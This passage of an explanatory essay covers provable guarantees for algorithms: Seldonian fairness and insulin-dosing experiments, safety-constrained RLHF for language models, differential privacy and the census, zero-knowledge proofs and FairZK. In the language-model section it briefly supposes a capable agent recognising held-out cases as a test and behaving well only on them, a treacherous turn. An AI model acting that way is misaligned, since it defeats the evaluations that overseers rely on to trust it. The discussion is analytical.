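This experiment is only weak evidence about the 5% failure rate. The researchers predicted each student's grade with a model trained on all the other students, so the 43,303 models had almost identical training data. A second experiment tested the failure rate much better, because the researchers drew new samples for each of 250 trials at each sample size. The task was to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0. They repeated the experiment for five *fairness measures*, formulas that compare how a system treats two groups of people.

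| Fairness measure | What it compares between men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The share predicted to reach 3.0, as a ratio | The lower share is at least 80% of the higher |
| Demographic parity | The same share, as a difference | 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | How often the model wrongly predicts a low grade for a good student | 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | How often it wrongly predicts a high grade for a weaker student | 0.2 |
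| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error | 0.35 |

The Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every measure and sample size, while standard methods typically broke it. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two existing methods for making models fairer, each broke it for at least one measure. The comparison was partly unfair, because Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact, and Fairlearn had to use equalized odds in place of measures its code did not cover. But with little data, both often failed on measures they were designed for.

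In exchange for this reliability, the Seldonian algorithms were sometimes less accurate on small samples and often returned no model on them. The limits were also loose. A limit of 0.15 on the difference in demographic parity would allow a model to predict success for 60% of men and 45% of women. The guarantee means that a model will probably stay within the limit, but someone still has to decide whether the limit is fair.

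### Adjusting insulin doses

The other main experiment involved calculators that tell people with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target) ÷ CF + carbohydrates in the meal ÷ CR

CF and CR are settings that vary from person to person. If CR is too small, the person injects too much insulin and their blood sugar can fall dangerously low. If it is too large, their blood sugar stays too high.

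Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. A simulated adult started with a range of settings that a doctor might suggest, and used different settings from that range each day. The Seldonian algorithm then either chose one of 27 narrower ranges or kept the original. Its constraint was that the new range must not increase low blood sugar, with δ set to 0.05. The algorithm tested all 27 ranges on the same data, and applied a much stricter test to each to keep the total risk of error at 5%.

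The researchers ran 200 trials with each amount of data, from a few days to a year. The Seldonian algorithm never chose a range that increased low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often did when it had little data, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. At about 75 days of data, the standard algorithm's failure rate fell to roughly 5% and the Seldonian algorithm began to return new settings frequently. So the Seldonian algorithm's main benefit was to prevent changes based on too little evidence.

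However, the new settings increased the time that the simulated patient spent with high blood sugar, which the researchers had not told the algorithm to avoid. When they constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm did not return a solution in any trial, because each of the 27 options either increased high blood sugar or did worse on the main objective.

Thomas and colleagues say that their method does not address harms the user never considered. High blood sugar is a well-known danger in diabetes, and the researchers could see it in their results. A harm that nobody thought to measure could go unnoticed for much longer. A formal proof has the same weakness when its specification leaves something out.

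### Why users have to choose a fairness measure

Letting users choose their own fairness measure is useful, but the choice is difficult because some measures conflict. For example, ProPublica found that the COMPAS software was more likely to wrongly flag black defendants than white ones as high-risk. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true, and that the second largely explained the first.

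The argument uses four quantities:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV is the precision, the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR is the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the software labels low-risk.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend but get a high-risk label.

They are related by an identity:

FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

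Suppose the software has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and get a high-risk label (70% of reoffenders) | 350 | 210 |
| All high-risk labels, if 70% are correct | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
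| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 0.30 | 90 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.13 |

This difference follows from the arithmetic, so no programmer can remove it while keeping the precision and the miss rate equal. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the software never wrongly labels anyone high-risk. In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending.

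Chouldechova also worked out how such differences could affect prison sentences. In the example, if a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, people who would not reoffend would serve an average of 3.6 extra months in group A and about 1.5 in group B. If the label led to extra support instead, the same difference would have a very different effect. Statistics alone therefore can't settle which measure to use, because the choice should depend on how people use the prediction.

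A Seldonian algorithm can expose the conflict but does not resolve it. If a user asks for two measures that no model can satisfy together, the algorithm should return no solution with high probability. If the limits are loose, however, it might still return a model. The false positive rates in the example differ by about 0.17, which is within the limit of 0.2 that Thomas and colleagues used for predictive equality.

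### When the new cases are different

The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. This assumption is demanding for decisions about people. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical classifier that predicts income from US state data. In the paper's tests, a classifier trained on data from 2014 could become less accurate and violate demographic parity more when applied to data from 2018.

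Researchers have since extended the method to some kinds of distribution shift. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) covers changes in the mix of groups. Suppose a model's average harm is 0.04 for younger patients and 0.16 for older ones. At a hospital where 30% of patients are older, the overall average is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.076, which is below a cap of 0.10. At one where 60% are older, it is 0.112, which exceeds the cap. The paper's algorithm, Shifty, uses what the user knows about the new population to calculate the upper limit for that population. The user has to supply either the exact share of each group or a range for it, as *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) explains.

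*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) removes the need to know the shares. They point out that if a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall approval rate can fall anywhere from 40% to 80% as the mix of groups changes. The largest possible change, 40 percentage points, is the demographic parity gap, so limiting the gap limits the change for every possible mix. Like Shifty, though, this method assumes that the people within each group stay the same.

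Base rates within groups can also change, for example if a disease becomes less common in one group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some fairness measures still hold after such a shift and others may not. Suppose a test flags 70% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in both groups. If half of each group is sick, the test flags 40% of each. If the sick share of one group falls to 30%, the test flags only 28% of that group, so demographic parity no longer holds. Equalized odds still holds because the error rates haven't changed. A user who expects base rates to change therefore has a practical reason to prefer equalized odds.

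Each of these fixes drops the assumption that nothing changes but adds one about what can change. This is an improvement when the user knows what to expect, as a hospital may know the ages of its patients.

The risk of an unacceptable model also grows with repeated use. If a company retrains a model every month with δ at 0.05, the chance of at least one unacceptable model in a year could be as high as 12 × 5%, or 60%. Thomas and colleagues list this as a problem for future work. The company could keep the yearly risk at 5% by using a smaller δ each month, but it would need more data.

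### From experiments to ordinary use

*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) presents software meant to make the method available to ordinary programmers. A user can build a constraint from blocks on a screen, such as "the difference between the approval rates for men and women is at most 0.15", and then set δ. The software works with neural networks as well as simpler models. In a test on invented house prices, the toolkit needed about 1,000 records before it could return a model.

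The only users Hoag and colleagues mention are six groups of graduate students. Seldonian ML's website, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, lists research on changing conditions, corrupted training data and machine-checked proofs of the guarantees, but names no hospital, company or public body that relies on the method. Thomas and colleagues described their insulin and grade experiments as proofs of principle that nobody should use directly. The evidence for these algorithms therefore comes from mathematics, simulations and old records, and does not include a measured reduction in harm to real patients or applicants.

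An organisation that adopted the method would also have to convince outsiders, perhaps with a cryptographic proof, that it had run the safety test honestly.

### Language models

Nothing in the safety test depends on how a model works, so researchers can try it on general-purpose systems too. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied it to three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their method, HC-RLHF, adapts a common way of training chatbots:

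1. They start with a data set in which people compared pairs of answers, judging separately which was more helpful and which was more harmful.
2. They use these judgements to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm.
3. They train the language model to give helpful answers while keeping its average harm score below a limit, with an extra margin.
4. They score its answers to held-out prompts and apply a t-test. If the upper limit on average harm is too high, the algorithm returns no solution, and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

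The team compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, which limits harm during training but has no final test. On 100 new prompts, the language model GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. In a single run at each of five limits on the average harm score, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. These misses are a reason for caution about the claim in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) that constrained training instills "robust rule-following", because training a model under a constraint doesn't ensure that the finished model meets it.

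To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with δ set to 0.1, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

The guarantee also limits only the average harm score, so many very harmless answers can offset a few terrible ones. If nine answers score −2 and one scores +10, the average is −0.8, which passes a limit of zero. Within the same framework, a developer could instead cap the share of answers that score above some threshold. Either way, the scores come from a learned model, and if that model gives a low score to clear instructions for making a poison, the t-test can't correct the mistake.

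Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also assumes that prompts stay the same after release, although users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

Many companies also use language models that someone else trained. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't regulate an existing model from another source. It contrasts the Seldonian guarantee with one that holds on average, which is less cautious but allows occasional violations. With a cap of 0.10 on the harm rate, for example, an average guarantee would allow half of all runs to produce a model with a rate of 0.01 and the other half a model with a rate of 0.19. A Seldonian guarantee with δ at 0.05 would allow no more than a 5% chance that a run produces a model above the cap.

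The usefulness of such a guarantee depends more on the task than on how general the model is. A police force that uses a language model only to sort reports could calculate an upper limit on the model's error rate from a random sample of those reports. For an agent that browses the web and runs code for hours, nobody can draw a random sample of next year's tasks, and scoring even one long series of actions may be difficult. A capable agent might also recognise the held-out cases as a test and behave well only on them, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which case collecting more of them would not help.

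## Proofs that software respects privacy and fair procedure

Some legal rights are precise enough for computer scientists to write part of them as a specification. People who fill in a census form have a right to confidentiality, and people who apply for a visa have a right to be judged by the same rules as other applicants. Researchers have found ways to prove that software respects both rights. These proofs mostly concern how a program handles data, so nobody has to foresee everything the program might do.

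### Differential privacy

Suppose a school announces that 41 of its pupils get free meals. A new pupil joins, and the next day the school announces 42. The school has not published any names, but everyone who knows about the new pupil now knows something about the family's income.

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a computation publishes. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. It requires the computation to include some randomness:

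Pr(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) is in S)

- M is the computation, such as a program that publishes a count.
- D and D′ are any two sets of data that differ only in one person's record.
- S is any set of possible results.
- ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. A smaller ε gives more privacy.
- e is about 2.718.

When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so including the new pupil makes any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so including the pupil can't make a result much less likely either.

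The simplest way to publish a count like this is the *Laplace mechanism*. The school adds a random number to the count, usually a small one, which can be positive or negative. The probability of a number x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|), so it falls as x gets further from zero.

To prove that this works, suppose the school publishes some number y. The probability of publishing y depends on its distance from the true count, which is either 41 or 42. The distances from y to 41 and to 42 differ by at most 1, so one probability is at most e^ε times the other, as the definition requires.

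The noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε. The last column of the table is for someone who already knows which of the other pupils get free meals and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the new pupil does.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | 95% of published counts fall within | The 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 14 | 30 of the true count | 52.5% |
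| 1 | about 1.4 | 3 of the true count | 73% |
| 10 | about 0.14 | 0.3 of the true count | 99.995% |

The noise is equally large whether the true count is 42 or 42 million. An error of 30 would make the school's figure useless but would be negligible in a national total. This is why most arguments about differential privacy concern small places and small groups.

Differential privacy limits only what people can learn because someone's data was included, so it doesn't prevent every unwelcome inference. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can conclude that a particular smoker is at risk, even if that smoker never took part.

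### How privacy losses add up

If an organisation publishes two results about the same people, the privacy losses add up. If the first result can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε₁ and the second by up to e^ε₂, together they can change it by up to e^(ε₁ + ε₂). An organisation therefore sets a limit on the total loss, called a *privacy budget*, and divides it among everything it wants to publish.

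Without a budget, the noise would soon stop protecting anyone. If the school published the same count 100 times at ε = 1, with new noise each time, anyone could average the results. The average would have a standard deviation of only 0.14, small enough to reveal the true count. The total privacy loss would be 100.

Privacy losses don't accumulate when each result is about different people. If each pupil attends only one school, a district can publish a count for every school at ε = 1, and each pupil's loss is still 1.

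The guarantee also holds whatever people later do with the results. No calculation on the published numbers can increase ε, even if an attacker has a faster computer or buys a file of names and addresses. Older privacy methods usually depend on a guess about what attackers know.

### The attack on the 2010 census

US law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. The Department of Commerce's order to the Bureau, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), cites sections 8 and 9(a) of Title 13 of the US Code for this duty. The law forbids publications that would let someone identify a particular person's data. It does not mention ε, so officials have to decide how much protection is enough.

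In the censuses from 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau relied on swapping to protect privacy (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, 2026). Swapping exchanges some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere. The Bureau then tested whether an attacker could work backwards from its published tables to the people in them.

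A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose the Bureau publishes four facts about a block with three residents:

1. Their average age is 24.
2. Their median age is 28.
3. Two of them are male.
4. The average age of the two males is 30.

The three ages add up to 72 and the males' ages to 60, so the female is 12. The median is 28, so one male is 28 and the other is 32. An attacker with a commercial list of names, addresses and ages could then match names to these records. If the tables also gave race, the attacker would learn these people's race, which was not on the commercial list.

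*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) did this for the whole country, using 34 sets of published tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The Census Bureau claimed that an attacker could correctly identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population, with an accurate outside file, or 52 million with the commercial data then on sale.

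Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that the tables are consistent with a "practically infinite number" of reconstructions, which would attach different identities to the same records. In the example above, without the median, the males could be 28 and 32, or 20 and 40, and an attacker could not tell which. Abowd and colleagues answer this objection well for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, where they found that an attacker could verify that the reconstruction was perfect. The objection still has force for the other blocks, where most people live.

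Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau had not worked out how many matches would happen by chance. If almost everyone on a block is white, an attacker who guesses "white" will usually be right without any reconstruction. Guessing the most common race or ethnicity on a block is always wrong for people who differ from it, so the result for them is the most worrying. Abowd and colleagues found 3.4 million such people whose answers an attacker could infer with 95% accuracy.

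### The 2020 census

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy. In April 2021 it released trial data with a total budget of ε = 12.2. After users asked for more accuracy, it raised the total to 19.61 in June for the redistricting data, which states use to redraw voting districts. Of this, 17.14 was for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing.

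An ε of 19.61 is very large. It allows one person's data to make a result about 330 million times as likely. In the worst case, someone with a one-in-a-million suspicion could become more than 99% certain. The Bureau also used bell-shaped noise instead of Laplace noise, which adds a probability, set at 1 in 10 billion, that the limit doesn't hold.

At this ε, the proof guarantees very little protection in the worst case, where an attacker already knows almost everything and combines every table perfectly. Real protection may be much better. Abowd and colleagues report that the 2020 system withstood their reconstruction attack, which is useful evidence, but their experiment tested only one kind of attack.

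The Bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine each state's seats in Congress, according to the NPR report *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Michigan Public, 2026). The noise affected the detailed figures within states.

Critics complained that these figures were inaccurate for small places. Part of the error came from correcting negative counts, because a table cannot show a negative number of residents. Suppose many blocks each have one resident from some group, and the noise is either +3 or −3. Half the blocks would show 4 residents and half would show −2, which the Bureau would have to raise to 0. The average would be 2, twice the true number. Since the state total is fixed, the Bureau would have to lower the counts for larger places to offset the extra residents.

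This simplifies what the Bureau did, but it is consistent with an analysis by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which found that the noise tends to raise rural counts and lower urban ones. The Center Square's *Census bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) cites both that analysis and the opposite complaint, from the law group America First Legal and its allies, that the method favoured cities over rural areas.

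Alabama, backed by 16 other states, sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method, arguing that the noise would interfere with redistricting. It later dropped the case, and Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* notes that the court dismissed it without prejudice, which left Alabama free to sue again. States across the country then drew their districts from the noisy data. America First Legal brought another case in 2025, but a three-judge court ruled that it was too late to sue. The group's new case challenges a different statistical technique. The courts have therefore not settled whether the confidentiality law requires or permits this kind of protection.

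### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce issued an order banning "noise infusion" from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The two agencies must now prefer *coarsening*, or publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or grouping ages into ranges. As a last resort they may use *suppression*, or withholding a number. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), the Census Bureau's leaders understand the ban to include swapping, so the Bureau can't simply go back to its 2010 methods.

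The department's spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. This concern is reasonable, because people may not trust a number that a government has deliberately changed. But coarsening cannot provide differential privacy. Suppose the school rounds its count to the nearest ten and publishes 50. A neighbour who knows of 44 other pupils with free meals can be certain that the new pupil is the 45th, since 44 would have been rounded to 40. Differential privacy rules out such certainty at any value of ε. Coarsening may still be safe enough in practice, but the Bureau has to judge each table by what it expects attackers to know.

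Fewer figures may also be safe to publish. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) cites a Bureau simulation in which only 10% of one economic dataset could be published without noise. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, who led the move to differential privacy, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data or both, and notes that even critics of the 2020 method worry about the ban.

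The first effects were delays. In August the Bureau indefinitely postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of households. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order. The one-year estimates came out on 29 October (Census State Data Centers, 2026), and on 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the five-year estimates in January 2027.

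The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the survey will fully comply by 2029. The 2020 census results will stay as they are. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish trial data in mid-2027 and ask for comments. It has marked its earlier research plan, *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, as out of date. A new president could revoke the order before 2030.

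None of this changes the mathematical privacy guarantee that the Laplace mechanism has provided since 2006, but such a guarantee protects people only while an institution is willing to accept less accurate results.

### A language model trained with differential privacy

Language models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data, including private details. A developer can try to filter such details out of the data or train the model not to reveal them, but neither method comes with a proof that the details will stay private.

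The VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, took a different approach. VaultGemma is a language model from Google with 1 billion parameters, which the team trained from the start with differential privacy. Training normally works by repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters so that it predicts text better. The private version changes each round of adjustment:

1. The software works out separately how each passage of text in a batch would change the parameters.
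2. It shrinks any change that is above a fixed size, so that no passage has much influence.
3. It adds the changes together, adds random noise to the total and updates the model.
4. It keeps track of the privacy loss, which builds up with every round.

The second step limits how much each passage can influence the language model, just as one pupil can change the school's count by at most 1. The developer can then work out how much noise to add.

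VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain passage was in the training data, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most about 88%, apart from a tiny probability that the limit fails. This guarantee is much stronger than the census's, but it protects passages instead of people. If ten passages mention the same person, the limit for that person rises to an ε of 20, about the same as for the 2020 census. The guarantee gives no useful protection to a secret that appears on hundreds of web pages.

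Many developers apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts an already trained model. The VaultGemma Team warns that this can create "a false sense of security", because the much larger body of text used in the first stage remains unprotected.

Privacy protection made VaultGemma less capable. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text written by several models. On topics in AI, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, while Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, averaged 51.9%. On scientific topics, the scores were 39.5% and 50.4%. GPT-2, a somewhat larger model that OpenAI released in 2019, scored 39.1% on the scientific topics, almost the same as VaultGemma.

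Privacy may not explain all of the difference, because Gemma 3 is a later design and Google trained VaultGemma on the data it had used for Gemma 2. But the noise makes it harder to learn anything that appears in only a few passages, whether it is a fact about an obscure chemical or about a private person. The VaultGemma Team acknowledges a gap in usefulness and expects better methods to narrow it.

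VaultGemma is small but general-purpose, since people can use or adapt it for many kinds of writing. It is therefore a counterexample to the strongest version of the safety claim, that nobody can guarantee anything important about a general system. The proof works because the specification is about training. Whatever a user asks, the answer depends on the training data only through the finished parameters, which the guarantee already covers. Nobody has to consider every possible question, as they would to prove that the model never gives dangerous advice.

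The guarantee covers nothing else, however. VaultGemma could still write a fraudulent email, and differential privacy in training does not protect a secret that a user later types into a chat. The proof also holds only if Google's software follows the procedure correctly, and outsiders have to trust that it does unless Google can prove that too.

### Showing that everyone faced the same rule

The same problem of trust arises when a government or a bank makes decisions by computer. An unsuccessful applicant may wonder whether the official rule decided the case or whether, in the words of *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), "some bureaucrat singled me out on a whim".

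Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the software, an obvious remedy, is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its source code, and for a system that learns from data, the code shows how it learns but not the rule it has learned. Publishing the rule for choosing tax audits would also help people evade tax. And publishing a program doesn't prove that officials used it.

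They propose designing software to prove *procedural regularity*, which means that an authority announced a set of rules and applied them consistently. One of their examples is the US diversity visa lottery, which offers a chance of a visa to people from countries with low rates of immigration to the United States. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results because a programming error had drawn more than 90% of the winners from the first two days of applications. About 22,000 people had already learned that they had won. That error was easy to notice, but nobody outside the department would notice if an official secretly arranged for a friend to win.

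The main tool is a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. An official attaches a long random number to a document, runs both through a hash function (a calculation that turns any input into a short string of characters), and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from the string, and the official can't later produce a different document that gives the same string. Without the random number, someone could guess that the document said "reject", put that word through the same function and see whether the strings matched.

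A lottery could use commitments like this:

1. Before the draw, the department commits to its program and to a secret random number.
2. It also commits to each application it receives, so that it can't alter one later.
3. Officials draw another random number in public, for example with numbered balls, and combine it with the secret one.
4. The program uses the combined number to choose the winners.
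5. Each applicant receives a proof that the committed program produced their result from their application and the combined number.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose an official's friend has a 1% chance of winning. If the official could choose the random number after seeing the applications, they could try 500 numbers and have a better than 99% chance of finding one that made the friend win. The commitment in the first step prevents this, and the public draw stops the official from choosing a lucky number in advance.

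A valid proof still doesn't show that the facts in an application are true, that the lottery is a good way to allocate visas, or that it should exclude people from countries that already send many immigrants. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy.

### Proving something without revealing it

The proof in the last step must not expose other people's applications. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. A well-known example uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Alice wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the balls are different colours without telling him which is which.

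Ben holds one ball in each hand, puts them behind his back and secretly decides whether to swap them. He shows them again and asks Alice if he swapped. She can always tell if the balls are different colours, but if they were the same colour she would have to guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince Ben that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

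Computer proofs rely on the same kind of surprise question. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. A citizen can prove that their income is below the limit without revealing it:

1. Software rewrites the rule as a long series of additions and multiplications.
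2. The citizen's computer carries these out on the secret income and encodes all the steps in a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 5x + 2 but usually far longer.
3. It commits to the polynomial.
4. The benefits office checks the polynomial at a few points that the citizen could not predict.

Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials can agree at relatively few points. Two different quadratics, for instance, are equal for at most two values of x. If the highest power in the polynomial is a million and there are 10^76 possible points, a false polynomial passes a random check with probability at most 1 in 10^70. In practice a hash function usually chooses the points, so the citizen can send the proof in a single message.

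The office also needs to know that the secret number is the citizen's real income. It could require a figure digitally signed by the tax authority, but then it is relying on the tax authority and not on the proof.

Kroll and colleagues extend these methods from proving that a rule is applied consistently to proving some things about its content, such as that a lender's rule never uses race. Such a rule can still discriminate, as the imagined bank's software does in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example. To rule out discrimination, a lender has to prove something about the effects of its decisions.

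### FairZK

One way to prove that a model is fair is to run it on a public dataset and show in zero knowledge that its predictions satisfy a fairness measure. This is slow, because each prediction needs its own proof. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an earlier system would take about four days (343,000 seconds) for a model with 62,000 parameters. The result also holds only for that dataset, so the model may still treat other people unfairly.

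Zhang and colleagues' system, FairZK, calculates a limit on a model's unfairness without running the model. It uses the model's secret parameters and public facts about the two groups, namely each group's average for each input, such as income, and the furthest that anyone in the group is from that average.

A model with one input shows how such a limit is possible. Suppose a bank scores each applicant by multiplying their income, in tens of thousands of dollars, by 0.4, adding a constant, and converting the result to a number between 0 and 1 with a standard S-shaped curve.

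1. The average incomes of the two groups differ by 0.5, or $5,000.
2. Everyone is within 1, or $10,000, of their own group's average.
3. The incomes of any two applicants from different groups therefore differ by at most 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5.
4. Multiplying by 0.4 turns this into a difference of at most 1.
5. The curve's slope is never more than a quarter, so the two scores differ by at most 0.25.

The groups' average scores therefore can't differ by more than 0.25 either, whoever applies, as long as the first two facts are true. The bank can prove in zero knowledge that it did this calculation on the model it has committed to, so the public learns the limit without learning the 0.4.

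FairZK uses more elaborate formulas that also work for neural networks with many layers. They depend on each layer's *spectral norm*, which measures how much the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. For a layer with F inputs and F outputs, calculating this inside a zero-knowledge proof normally takes a number of steps proportional to F³. FairZK proves the answer in about F² steps, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes roughly a million steps instead of a billion.

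This made proofs practical for much larger models. FairZK produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, which the team estimates is about 10,000 times as fast as earlier methods. On models that allowed a direct comparison, it was 3.1 to 1,789 times as fast as other approaches. These models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan.

A bank that used FairZK would also have to prove that it used the same model for real decisions. The bank would have published a commitment to the model, so a customer could in principle check that this model made a particular decision. Zhang and colleagues describe this check but concentrate on proving that the model is fair.

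The limit applies to average scores, which can mislead if the bank approves everyone above a cutoff. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49. The averages differ by only 0.02, but with a cutoff of 0.50 the bank would approve all of the first group and none of the second. The public needs to know how the bank turns scores into decisions, and the proof should also cover that step.

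Someone also has to choose what to prove. The main formulas are for demographic parity, and Zhang and colleagues explain how to extend them to equal opportunity. As the COMPAS case showed, a model often can't satisfy every reasonable fairness measure, so a bank could choose the measure on which its model looks best and publish a valid proof for it.

FairZK handles new applicants better than a proof about one dataset, because its limit holds for anyone who fits the public facts. But those facts have to be true of the people who apply. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking them from Census Bureau statistics. The average income of a region may be quite different from that of people who want a loan from one bank, and the bank can't tell from an average how far the most unusual applicant is from it. The Bureau's new preference for coarser statistics could make suitable facts harder to find for small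 groups. The bank could instead calculate the facts from data on its own past customers and prove that it did so correctly, but the limit may fail when a different kind of customer starts to apply.

Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning aims to show that a model produced a given answer, and that little of it covers training or data preparation. Proofs about answers already work for general-purpose models, though slowly. One system described by Zhang and colleagues takes 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, so proofs for 1,000 applications would take more than ten days.

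An authority that used a language model to assess visa applications could therefore prove that it used the same model, with the same instructions, for everyone. This would stop an official from secretly using different instructions for a friend. But the model might still reject one applicant and accept another because of a trivial difference in the wording of their applications. Applicants could then have valid proof that they were all assessed by the same procedure without knowing what rule, if any, decided their cases.

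## Measuring the safety of narrow systems in use

Finding out whether a system does more good than harm requires looking at what happens to people once it is running. Researchers have done this for driverless cars, for two programs that help hospitals decide which patients need attention, and for the software that orders posts on a social network. Each system has one bounded task, but the harm is much easier to count for some than for others.

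### How many miles without a death

Most people would first want to know whether driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. But deaths are rare, with 1.09 for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

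The simplest case is a fleet that has driven m miles and killed nobody:

1. Suppose the cars cause r deaths per mile on average, and every mile carries the same independent risk.
2. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, so the chance of driving m miles without one is (1 − r)^m.
3. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rm).
4. If r were high enough to make that chance less than 5%, a clean record would be surprising. The chance is exactly 5% when rm = ln 20, which is about 3.
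5. After m miles without a death, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the death rate is at most 3 ÷ m.

The same rule applies to the shopkeeper's 300 working light bulbs, since 3 ÷ 300 is 1%. To show that they match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. (Under Hoeffding's inequality, which takes no account of how rare deaths are, they would need about 13 quadrillion.) A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. If one person died in that time, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

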